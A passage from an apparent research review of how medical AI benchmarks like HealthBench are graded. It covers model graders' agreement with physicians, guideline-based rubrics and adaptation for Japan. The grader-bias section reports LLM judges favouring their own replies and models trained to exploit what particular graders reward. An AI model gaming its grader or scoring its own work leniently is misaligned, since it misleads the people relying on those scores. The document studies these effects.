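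Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with each other is a lower standard than it may seem. Suppose that every case has a correct verdict and that each physician independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two physicians then disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. The observed disagreement rate of about 22% implies that $e$ is about 0.126. A perfect grader would therefore agree with a physician 87% of the time, while two physicians agree with each other 78% of the time. A grader that only matches the 78% makes as many mistakes as one physician, and those mistakes aren't averaged out with other graders' verdicts.

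The result also depends on which physicians the grader is compared with. Zheng and colleagues compared three graders for their Chinese benchmark with two groups of physicians. In the junior group, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, while all 45 in the senior group ranked above resident. All three graders agreed slightly more with the junior group. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 0.779 against the junior group and 0.738 against the senior one.

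### Criteria that the test leaves out

OpenAI's meta-evaluation tests GPT-4.1 only on the 34 consensus criteria, not on the thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations. Such criteria made up about 85% of those in the rubrics Agnoli and colleagues used.

There is some reason to expect better grading on specific criteria than on consensus criteria, since graders from different companies agree more often on the specific ones. But specific criteria can also require medical knowledge that general ones don't, such as recognising that a reply describes the right drug under another name.

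Hisada and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether a model can grade in the physicians' place. They compared nine grader configurations with physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria from their Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, after a group of authors had resolved the physicians' disagreements. Macro F1 ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B. The physicians scored 0.756 against each other, so every grader appears to outperform them.

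That comparison favours the graders because it measures them against a corrected standard, while it measures the physicians against one another's uncorrected verdicts. Under the same simple model of independent mistakes, physicians who agree with each other 75.6% of the time would each give the correct verdict about 86% of the time. The graders therefore look roughly as reliable as one physician. Even the best grader's scores for individual conversations differed from the physicians' by 0.144 on average, and GPT-6.1-Sol's differed by 0.261. GPT-4.1 was not among the nine graders.

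### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement can be high even when the grader is often wrong. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, point out that HealthBench's meta-evaluation has no standard of truth apart from the physicians' opinions. They examined all 5,105 cases where the criterion was that a reply contains no factually incorrect information. GPT-4.1 and two physicians judged each case, and "yes" means the judge found no error.

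| GPT-4.1 | Physicians | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 3,175 |
| Yes | Split | 1,050 |
| Yes | Both no | 246 |
| No | Both yes | 221 |
| No | Split | 208 |
| No | Both no | 205 |

All three judges agree in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. Kaul and Khurshid assume that these unanimous verdicts are correct and consider two extreme possibilities for the rest. If GPT-4.1 is wrong in all the other cases, it is 66.2% accurate and the physicians are 87.6% accurate. If it is right in all of them, it is 100% accurate and the physicians are 78.5% accurate. Both possibilities produce the same table, so the table can't show which is closer to the truth.

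Neither extreme is likely. GPT-4.1 would be only 66.2% accurate if it were wrong in all 1,258 cases where the physicians split, even though one physician agreed with it each time. Its accuracy could be even lower, because all three judges could have made the same mistake in some unanimous verdicts.

The counts also show that simple agreement is a weak test of a grader. A grader that always answered "yes" would agree with a randomly chosen physician 78.8% of the time. GPT-4.1 does so 78.5% of the time, and the two physicians agree with each other 75.4% of the time. By macro F1, GPT-4.1 scores 0.62, the physicians score 0.63 against each other, and the grader that always says "yes" scores 0.44. GPT-4.1 therefore grades about as well as a physician by this measure, but it passed 246 of the 451 replies in which both physicians found an error.

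We can narrow the range by assuming that every reply either contains an error or doesn't, and that the three judges make their mistakes independently. The six counts are then just enough to calculate how often each judge is wrong. GPT-4.1 comes out about 88% accurate and a physician about 85%, but GPT-4.1 would catch only 53% of the replies that contain errors, compared with 73% for a physician. GPT-4.1 is more accurate overall because most replies are free of errors and it rarely flags an error that isn't there.

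These estimates are reliable only if the assumption of independence holds, and the counts can't test it. All three judges might miss a subtle error, and GPT-4.1 may have learned the same outdated advice as the physicians. Checking the disputed claims against evidence from outside the panel, such as trials and dosing tables, would help detect these shared errors.

### When there is no correct answer to check

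The objection changes when a criterion is evaluative. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the ultimate arbiters of empathy, social norms and ethics. If the right tone is whatever people judge it to be, GPT-4.1 can't be wrong about tone when it agrees with everyone. Agreement is then the right thing to measure, but someone still has to decide whose judgments GPT-4.1 should agree with.

HealthBench's data are least informative when physicians disagree, which is when a consistent bias in the grader would matter. If two physicians split, any verdict agrees with one of them and disagrees with the other. A grader that always sides with the physician who worries about missed emergencies therefore gets the same simple agreement on those cases as one that picks a side at random. But the random grader would give both views equal influence on the benchmark, while the consistent grader would let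 one view decide every contested verdict.

When two physicians disagreed on the factual criterion, GPT-4.1 agreed with the one who found no error in 1,050 of 1,258 cases (83%). It may have been right, since the other physician could have been too strict. A similar tendency in judging whether a referral is clear enough would be a choice between values, and no physician agreed to leave that to GPT-4.1. To detect such a tendency, OpenAI would need many more than two physicians per reply, so that it could compare GPT-4.1's verdicts with the share of physicians on each side.

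### Changing the grader

Graders differ a great deal in strictness. *MAM-AI* tests five of them. The table shows how often each grader matched the physicians' verdict where the physicians agreed, and the macro F1 calculated from those figures.

| Grader | Physicians say met | Physicians say not met | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
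| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians. It may have been too strict, or it may have detected faults that both physicians missed, and its rate of agreement with them can't show which. The team chose gpt-oss-120b for its own evaluation, partly because that model's overall share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'. Choosing by macro F1 would have favoured Llama 4 Maverick or Nemotron-253B, although they missed around half of the failures.

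Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o-mini as its default grader, and some of its scores differ sharply from those OpenAI reported. Inspect Evals reran three models on 250 conversations from each version of the benchmark. The last two columns show error rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Full, OpenAI | Full, rerun | Hard, OpenAI | Hard, rerun | Consensus errors, OpenAI | Consensus errors, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
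| o1 | 0.42 | 0.398 | 0.08 | 0.180 | 8% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.387 | 0.02 | 0.205 | 12% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.466 | 0.19 | 0.243 | 8% | 19.4% |

In a separate run, o3 scored 0.505, compared with the 0.60 OpenAI reported. On all 5,000 conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.32 with both graders, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 with one grader to 0.22 with the other.

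Low scores tend to rise and high scores tend to fall, as one would expect from a less reliable grader, because random mistakes give undeserved credit to poor replies and take deserved credit from good ones. If GPT-4o-mini reversed 14% of GPT-4.1's verdicts at random, error rates of 8% and 12% on the consensus criteria would become about 20% and 23%, close to what Inspect Evals found. This is only one possible explanation, but if it is right, the choice of grader affects how far apart the models appear to be.

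Other things changed besides the grader. Inspect Evals tested a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had withdrawn the March 2025 version. The smaller samples also add uncertainty, with standard errors of about 0.02. Errors of that size are too small to explain Claude's rise from 0.02 to 0.205 on HealthBench Hard, though differences in settings or in the choice of conversations could have contributed.

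Inspect Evals also tried three graders on the meta-evaluation, including GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found no statistically significant difference, so it kept GPT-4o-mini. But the three did not include GPT-4.1, and graders with similar agreement can still give different scores. In the *MAM-AI* data, Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron-253B have almost the same macro F1, but Llama passes considerably more of the replies that physicians failed.

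*Judging the Judges* (2026) isolates the grader's effect by scoring the same replies twice, with GPT-4o-mini and with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company. The researchers had trained the models that wrote the replies to satisfy rubrics, using various language models as judges. The model trained with GPT-4o as its judge scored 33.5 out of 100 when GPT-4o-mini graded it and 28.5 when GLM did. The one trained with GPT-4o-mini dropped from 33.9 to 30.8, and one trained with DeepSeek-v3.1 dropped by less than a point. Training seems to have taught some models what GPT graders in particular reward, which GPT-4o-mini then scored as better medicine.

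A different grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Farrow and colleagues inserted invented claims (hallucinations) into replies and graded the original and altered versions with GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. Each grader gave the altered reply a lower score in no more than half of the pairs. If no criterion mentions the invented claim, even a perfect grader may have no reason to deduct points.

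### Graders that favour their own replies

OpenAI uses its own model to grade replies on HealthBench, where it compares its models with those of other companies. This would bias the comparison if graders favoured replies from models in their own family. Pombal and colleagues tested for this on HealthBench by having 12 models write replies and grade one another's. They then counted how often each grader was more favourable than the majority verdict of five large models.

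GPT-5 was too favourable to its own replies 1.54 times as often as to those of unrelated models. After correcting for each grader's general strictness, it gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself nearly 11. The Llama and Claude graders were too favourable to their own replies no more often than to others'. The evidence on related models is less clear. GPT-5 was also more often too favourable to gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, but scored that model slightly low overall.

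The bias was stronger for criteria on communication and emergency referrals than for those on accuracy. The first two are largely the subjects on which physicians' values differ, so a grader's own preferences may have the most influence where the panel's guidance is least clear. The bias was also stronger for criteria that describe faults than for those that describe merits.

The reference in this study is a vote among language models, not physicians, so GPT-5 might have recognised real merits in its replies that the other models overlooked. Pombal and colleagues partly address this possibility with programming tasks, where running the code shows whether it works. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. The gap narrowed but mostly remained when they compared failures that were similarly hard to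 judge.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias outside HealthBench. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising clinicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names slightly reduced the effect, so the models were probably responding to a familiar style rather than deliberately promoting themselves. Ranking whole answers gives a judge more freedom than marking one criterion. The researchers have not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' views.

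Neither study tested GPT-4.1, so the size of any advantage it gives OpenAI's models on HealthBench is unknown. Using graders from several companies is a partial remedy. In Pombal and colleagues' programming tests, a majority vote of five models reduced the bias towards GPT-5's replies from a factor of 20 to about 4. Flathers and colleagues graded their mental health conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to measure differences between graders. A panel still needs a rule for combining its verdicts, and a majority vote among three models can overrule the one that agrees with the physicians.

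## Physician opinion compared with guidelines, evidence and local practice

A grader that agreed with the physicians on every criterion would still reproduce any mistakes in their rubrics. *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) objects that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of stronger kinds of clinical evidence, and warns that its rubrics may therefore turn regional biases and individual physicians' quirks into a standard.

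Evidence hierarchies rank sources by how well they guard against error. Systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question, usually come first, followed by single randomised trials and then by studies that observe patients without assigning treatments. Expert opinion comes last, partly because, as Kaul and Khurshid also mention, physicians never see what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment. Most sore throats clear up within about a week, so a physician who prescribes antibiotics for all of them will see nearly every patient recover and may credit the drug.

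Mutisya and colleagues expect these problems to be worst in low- and middle-income countries. They point to sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases (infections such as river blindness that mainly affect poor communities) and to criteria that don't match regional guidelines. They are concerned about training too, because a developer who rewards a model for meeting the criteria also teaches it the physicians' habits.

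The Japanese adaptation *JHealthBench-L* offers some support for the worry about quirks. Hisada and colleagues report that over a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics, not from translation or differences between countries. The contradictory criteria on stopping a medication, for example, come from a conversation in which a breastfeeding mother on the antidepressant sertraline asks when to take her dose so that she feels less groggy. One criterion rewards suggesting that she might split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up, and the other penalises recommending such changes without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. The rubric also gives 5 points for suggesting caffeine and deducts 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding.

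The Japanese physicians changed the weight for suggesting a skipped dose from +7 to −10, because stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse. They also added that 200–300 mg of caffeine a day has little effect on breast milk. This evidence about quantity was enough to reconcile the two caffeine criteria, which had looked like conflicting opinions.

### GRADE and the proposed remedy

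Mutisya and colleagues propose tying the rubrics to clinical practice guidelines that use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating evidence and recommendations. The trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) describes GRADE as the method behind guidelines from the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a network best known for its systematic reviews.

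Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict one another, involve different patients or treatments from those in question, or include too few events for a precise estimate, or if unpublished results seem to be missing. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large.

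The guideline panel then makes a recommendation and labels it strong or conditional. It considers the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefits and harms, what patients value, cost and feasibility. A strong recommendation can therefore rest on weak evidence. For example, a panel can strongly recommend that people with crushing chest pain call an ambulance, even though no trial has randomly assigned such people to stay at home.

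Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a guideline. If the guideline changed, the benchmark's maintainers could find every criterion that relied on the old version. Criteria with better evidence would count for more, and local circumstances could override a general rule. For instance, a guideline might recommend an urgent brain scan after a suspected stroke, while an override for a district hospital without a scanner might give credit for arranging a transfer. They want to keep HealthBench's transparency and its physicians' involvement.

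Weighting criteria only by the certainty of their evidence could make urgent advice worth less than routine advice. Suppose criteria with high-certainty evidence keep all their points and those with low-certainty evidence keep half. A 10-point criterion about calling an ambulance might drop to 5, while a 6-point criterion about a well-tested cholesterol drug would stay at 6.

Using the strength of the recommendation would avoid this result. But that strength includes a guideline panel's view of how to balance benefits, harms and costs, so HealthBench would be replacing its own physicians' value judgments with the panel's. The panel would at least have a systematic review to work from, and under GRADE it should explain its reasoning, whereas HealthBench's weights come without explanations.

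### How far guidelines already support the criteria

Kaul and Khurshid found that a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document directly supported approximately 86% of the HealthBench Professional criteria about clinical facts or decisions. One would expect a low percentage if the rubrics mostly contained personal opinion.

This answers the charge of idiosyncrasy fairly well, at least for that benchmark, but Kaul and Khurshid regard the figure as a problem. They cite large studies from the United States (2003) and Australia (2012) in which patients' care followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. They suspect that physicians given an abstract grading task defer to documents instead of drawing on everything they know. They also cite a 2022 study finding that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, perhaps because they give relatives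 more individual care.

However, the 86% is the share of written criteria with a matching passage, while the 55% to 60% is the share of recommended care that patients received. A physician may sincerely write that a patient with diabetes needs a yearly eye examination, but the patient may miss the appointment or the clinic may have no camera. Forgetfulness and outdated training also lower adherence. The gap therefore doesn't show that physicians left private knowledge out of the rubrics.

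Kaul and Khurshid's 86% doesn't settle the question for the original HealthBench either, because that benchmark has different rubrics and many more conversations with laypeople. Its consensus criteria deal largely with how to behave towards a user, and the 86% excludes non-clinical criteria.

A rubric could have complete guideline support and still have the regional bias that worries Mutisya and colleagues. A passage from an American guideline would count as support even if the user lived in Kenya and the Kenyan guideline recommended something else. Checking existing criteria also can't reveal missing ones, so a lack of conversations about sleeping sickness wouldn't lower the percentage of criteria with guideline support.

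### The limits of guidelines

Guidelines are also a product of expert opinion. Kaul and Khurshid describe them as consensus statements that typically take years to write, so a new trial can make a recommendation obsolete long before the next edition. Recording the version would show which criteria rely on an old edition but wouldn't speed up the next one. Linking criteria to guidelines also creates continuing work because standards change. Hisada and colleagues give Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure and its 2026 policy on catch-up HPV vaccination as examples.

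Guidelines also suit typical patients better than unusual ones. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet, adapted from a published case report. She took diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling, furosemide to drain the excess fluid, and potassium tablets because furosemide lowers potassium. She often failed to take her medicines. Her physician replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified her regimen.

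OpenEvidence, an AI tool that cites guidelines and other medical literature, recommended more furosemide and two additional types of drug. Its advice followed the guidelines for heart failure but didn't account for one medicine causing the symptom that another was treating. Kaul and Khurshid chose this case to expose a weakness, so it doesn't show how often guidelines lead to bad advice. A physician writing a rubric might also have missed the connection. But the case shows why a guideline-based benchmark would still need someone to judge whether the guideline fits the patient.

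Fear of blame may make people rely on guidelines too much. Kaul and Khurshid note that following a guideline can help protect an American physician against a malpractice claim, though departing from one isn't in itself malpractice. An answer that follows a guideline may therefore be easy to defend even when it isn't the best one for the patient.

Guidelines also provide little basis for many communicative criteria. A stroke guideline can establish that treatment is urgent, but it is unlikely to specify whether a chatbot should put the warning in its first sentence or how many rare causes of a headache it should mention. If a benchmark required criteria to be based on guidelines, it would have to drop or exempt such criteria, and exempting them would still leave it dependent on opinion for most of what the consensus criteria measure.

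The choice of guidelines can also introduce regional bias. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. They extracted 32,155 recommendations, recorded the strength and level of evidence for each, and generated a test conversation for each one. The eight models they tested followed between 21.8% and 63.2% of the recommendations.

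The collection shows that guideline-based testing is feasible on a large scale. However, about 88% of its recommendations came from Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the United States and Australia, and none came from a national body in Africa, India or the Arab world. The World Health Organization's guidelines partly fill this gap, though 45% of its recommendations in the collection concern preventive medicine. These shares describe only the guidelines that one team gathered. But a benchmark built on this collection could be more regionally biased than one written by physicians who had practised in 60 countries.

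### Patients' outcomes as the standard

Kaul and Khurshid would rely less on physicians and guidelines and more on what happened to patients after treatment. They would evaluate a model by having it predict the results of completed randomised trials. Where no trial exists, they would estimate the treatment's effect from patient records kept out of the model's training data.

Kaul and Khurshid started from a recent review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and examined the 789 that nominally tested treatment. About 89% of these used guidelines or human opinion as the standard. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks that focused on treatment and used real outcomes.

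Patient outcomes can show that a belief shared by nearly all physicians is wrong. Kaul and Khurshid cite screening tests for breast, prostate and lung cancer, which randomised trials showed to be less worthwhile than expected. Some cancers grow too slowly to cause harm, and treating them can injure the patient. Before those trials, a panel of physicians might well have given 8 points to a reply that recommended screening, because finding a cancer early seems obviously good. Adding more physicians to the panel would probably not have helped.

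Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that trials have several weaknesses too. Small trials can miss real effects, and patients may drop out. Strict entry rules can exclude people such as the 87-year-old with several conditions. A trial also measures an average effect, so a drug that helps 60 patients in 100 and harms 10 may be a good choice for the group but a bad one for a particular person. Data on individual participants can help with this, but estimates for small groups are less certain.

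Most HealthBench criteria concern what a reply should contain, but trials of treatments don't test whether advice about them works. Researchers could test the advice by randomly assigning users different replies. Suppose a blunt warning, compared with a calm one, led to two fewer deaths and 600 more needless hospital visits among 100,000 people asking about chest pain. That result would be much better evidence than a physician's guess about how people react to warnings.

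The trial would show that the blunt warning causes 300 needless visits for each death it prevents, but people would still have to judge whether that is acceptable. Most would probably accept it, but they might disagree at 30,000 visits per death, especially if the visits delayed care for others. Somebody must also decide which outcomes to count, because a study that recorded only deaths would leave out the users who spent a night terrified over a pulled muscle.

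Health economists try to put different outcomes on one scale. Quality-adjusted life years, which Kaul and Khurshid mention as a possible measure, count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in full health. Researchers commonly get these fractions by asking people how they would trade length of life against quality of life, then averaging the answers. This method therefore also aggregates values, though they can be the public's instead of physicians'.

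### Chest pain in Brazil and Japan

Local practice can change the right answer even when everyone accepts the same evidence. One HealthBench conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerns sudden chest pain. Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies against a Japanese translation of its rubric and against a version that physicians had adapted to Japan.

The translated rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number (191, 192 or 193). None of the 54 replies, three from each of 18 models, met this criterion. Forty-eight met it after the physicians changed the number to Japan's 119. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number.

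One of the 48 responses, from Claude Opus 5.5, told the user to call 119, not to drive, and to use Japan's telephone advice line, #7119. It scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the adapted one, although the verdicts differed on only four of the 25 criteria. To earn the 9 points on the translated rubric, a model would have had to give a person in Japan the wrong phone number.

The translated rubric also penalised the reply for not telling the user to take aspirin, which is harder to judge than a telephone number. Trials have shown that aspirin reduces deaths from heart attacks. But someone with chest pain may not know whether they have a heart attack or a torn aorta, which aspirin could make worse. The best advice could depend on how soon an ambulance will arrive, whether the emergency operator can ask about bleeding and allergies, and whether people usually have aspirin at home.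 Physicians in remote Brazil and central Tokyo could agree about the trials and still give different instructions.

An international guideline might support the aspirin criterion, so linking the two would not remove the problem. The rubric would need the kind of local override that Mutisya and colleagues propose, and the grader would need the user's location. If the conversation doesn't indicate the location, "call your local emergency number" may be the best advice a model can give.

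### Counting the mismatches

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, tried to measure how much of HealthBench would fit Japan. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify all 5,000 conversations and their rubrics.

| Fit with Japan | Conversations | Rubric criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable as written | 4,106 | 1,956 |
| Suitable after adjustment | 716 | 2,855 |
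| Unsuitable | 133 | 189 |

The researchers conclude that over 60% of the criteria need changing or don't fit Japan at all. But HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, and the counts in the right-hand column add up to exactly 5,000. The model therefore seems to have given one label to each conversation's whole rubric, so that a single American helpline could put an otherwise suitable rubric in the second row. If mismatches occurred at random in just 8% of criteria, about 60% of rubrics with 11 criteria would contain at least one:

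$$1 - 0.92^{11} \approx 0.60$$

The true share of mismatched criteria could be higher or lower, since mismatches probably cluster in certain conversations.

No physician checked the classifications, and at least one, for a criterion about unsupervised use of the strong steroid clobetasol, is doubtful. The model classified the criterion as unsuitable because Japan requires a prescription for the drug. The United States does too, so this may be a dispute about safe advice rather than a difference between countries.

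The same study found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.446 when it answered in Japanese, compared with 0.479 in OpenAI's original results. In one conversation about diet and diabetes, it recommended tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) as sources of protein. The grader marked a criterion as unmet partly because the reply didn't mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Another reason it gave was that the reply didn't recommend eating more protein to feel full, so the mismatch in foods may not have decided the result.

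For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 propose changes and cite Japanese sources. A specialist physician accepted or revised each proposal, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The final version has 1,022 criteria, of which 335 (33%) contain changes specific to Japan. Some replace a helpline, while others change the stages of high blood pressure or the choice of a blood thinner. The 33% isn't an estimate for HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers selected patient-facing conversations and deliberately included many that seemed to need changes.

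To see how much the changes mattered, the researchers used the 44 conversations whose text was the same in both versions. They graded the same replies against the translated criteria and the adapted criteria.

| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| New translation only | 10.7% |
| Adaptation to Japan | 25.5% |
| Any change in wording | 17.7% |

The first row reflects the grader's inconsistency, so changes in wording account for roughly 10 of the 17.7 percentage points. Some of these changes fixed faults in the original rubrics and were unrelated to Japan.

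The effect on overall scores was much smaller. The average for the 18 models rose by only 0.027, and about 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each gained between 0.07 and 0.08, while several smaller models gained nothing. The strongest models had probably not received credit under the translated rubrics for knowing how Japanese healthcare works. A developer choosing among these models might reach the same decision with either version, but one who trained a model on the translated rubrics would be rewarding it for advice suited to another country.

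The researchers budgeted about one hour of physicians' time per conversation, so adapting all 5,000 conversations would take about 5,000 hours for each country. Simply replacing names would be faster but can hide mismatches with local practice. In one draft, a Japanese institution had replaced a foreign one, although the service in question doesn't exist in Japan.

Other researchers have written new tests for particular countries. Zheng and colleagues wrote one for China, noting that HealthBench is in English and includes no guidelines specific to China. Hisada and colleagues mention *HealthBench-BR*, which takes its questions from Brazilian guidelines.

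*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* describes a similar effort in Kenya. Kenyan clinicians and five models answered 507 locally written cases, and physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines, while the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The clinicians had more than a 90% chance of a rating of at least 4 on only two of the 11 qualities, one of which was relevance to the local context. A benchmark that tested only agreement with guidelines would have missed one of the clinicians' main strengths.

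## Why models outscore physicians, and how OpenAI uses the scores

Physicians score poorly on criteria that other physicians wrote. OpenAI had physicians write replies to HealthBench conversations, with and without help from its models. Inspect Evals lists the results.

| Who wrote the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
| Physicians with September 2024 models (GPT-4o, o1-preview) | 0.31 |
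| Physicians with April 2025 models (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.48 |
| April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

A score of 0.13 on a rubric with 20 positive points means fewer than 3 points after deductions. Inspect Evals doesn't give the number of replies or a margin of error. o3 alone scored 0.60 on the full benchmark, so the 0.49 presumably comes from a different mix of models or conversations.

Physicians came much closer to the models on HealthBench Professional, where they had unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder reports that they scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's chatbot for medical professionals. Without that product's search and other tools, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and Grok 4.20 scored below the physicians at 36.1.

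The two benchmarks contain different conversations, and only HealthBench Professional had a length adjustment from the start, so the difference in physicians' scores doesn't show that time and web access tripled the quality of their replies. The physicians may also have been helped by HealthBench Professional's red-teaming conversations, which target weaknesses in the models.

### Do the models know more?

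The simplest explanation is that the models give better answers. If physicians knew important things that the models had missed, adding them to the models' drafts should have raised the score, but it didn't with the April 2025 drafts. However, the physicians may have changed very little, or their additions and cuts may have cancelled out. For example, deleting a paragraph on rare causes of headache might have improved the reply for a worried reader but lowered its score.

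Tests with a known right answer make it easier to tell knowledge from thoroughness. *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Kumail Shah, 2026) describes a study published in Science that used real emergency cases. When patients first arrived, o1 named the correct diagnosis or a close one 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50–55% for physicians. On another task, o1 received a perfect score for explaining its reasoning and next steps in 98% of cases, compared with 35% for physicians.

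The model led by 12 to 17 percentage points at naming the illness and by 63 points at writing out the reasoning. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that models lead physicians less in knowledge than in writing down everything a grader looks for. A physician may, for example, consider a blood clot in the lung, rule it out and never mention it. The study used only written information, so it didn't test what physicians learn by looking at a patient.

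OpenAI also has some evidence that ChatGPT for Clinicians is better than physicians at finding sources. In 355 cases, three physicians each specified the correct sources for an answer, and ChatGPT cited those sources more often than physicians did. This could reflect better research, but a reply that cites more sources is also more likely to include the right ones.

### How much length can explain

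Physicians may also lose points because they write shorter replies. OpenAI's own length adjustment gives a rough idea of how many. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety and performance of that model, now applies an adjustment to the original HealthBench as well. It deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. For length to explain the whole gap between unaided physicians and the April 2025 models, the models would have had to write about 6,000 characters more per reply, or roughly 1,000 words:

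$$\frac{49 - 13}{2.99} \times 500 \approx 6{,}000$$

Length seems unlikely to explain the whole 36-point gap between the April 2025 models and the physicians. The five newer models in the system card wrote responses averaging between 1,760 and 2,313 characters on HealthBench. If the April 2025 models wrote 2,000 characters more than the physicians, length would explain 12 of the 36 points.

The 12 points could be an underestimate, because the rate is based on how models' scores change with length. The first few hundred characters of a reply probably affect the score much more than the last few hundred. A physician who answers in two sentences might miss most of the rubric, and two more sentences could earn far more than 3 points.

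### Ideal replies and ordinary ones

Physicians writing a rubric list what a perfect reply would contain, but when answering a patient they have to decide what to say now. Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap in China, where physicians' answers met only about ten of 30 criteria on average. It may be fair to hold a chatbot to a standard that no busy clinician meets, since it has no other patients waiting. But a score of 0.13 then measures the distance from an ideal and is weak evidence of whether a physician's reply would have harmed anyone.

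Physicians also differ on what an ideal reply includes. Suppose that three physicians each think a reply about fever should mention five things. Two of the five are the same for all three physicians, and each physician has three more that neither colleague thought of. A physician's own reply would score 100% on that physician's rubric but only 40% on each colleague's. A reply that mentioned all 11 things would score 100% on every rubric, although each physician might find it too long.

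Models may have this kind of advantage because they learn from the writing and preferences of many people, so they can produce replies that include something for each of them. A physician normally relies on their own judgment. If this explains much of the gap, the models score higher partly because they are better at predicting a mixture of physicians' priorities, which is a different skill from knowing more medicine.

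### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would be to have physicians reply to a conversation before writing its rubric. If their replies scored badly on their own rubrics, the rubrics would describe an ideal that the physicians don't follow in practice. If their replies scored well on their own rubrics but badly on their colleagues', differing priorities would better explain physicians' low scores.

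Researchers could test the effect of length by giving physicians and models the same word limit. They could also report credit lost on positive criteria separately from penalties. If physicians missed many positive criteria but made few dangerous errors, they would probably be writing too little, whereas frequent wrong doses would suggest that they lacked knowledge. To find out which replies are better for patients, researchers would need to randomly assign users to receive physician or model replies and compare what the users understood and did.

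OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a comparison of physicians and models that didn't use rubrics. Physicians replied to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared their replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 replies. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free ChatGPT users, above those of physicians and older models across accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions.

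This is good evidence that the models' lead doesn't come only from adding up points or from a biased model grader. It is weaker evidence that the lead doesn't come from longer replies, since OpenAI doesn't report matching the replies for length, and completeness was one of the qualities. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 Instant had fewer failures than the physicians, and gives three examples: not adapting to local healthcare, missing warning signs or referrals, and not asking for needed context. All three are omissions, which are more likely in a short reply.

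OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew which replies came from a model, and it gives no margin of error. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI ran these tests itself and hadn't published the results for outside review. Independent researchers could repeat the comparison with replies of equal length and a panel of both patients and physicians.

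### The latest scores

The most recent scores for OpenAI's models also come from OpenAI. The GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September 2026, compares five models on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench, no length adjustment | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
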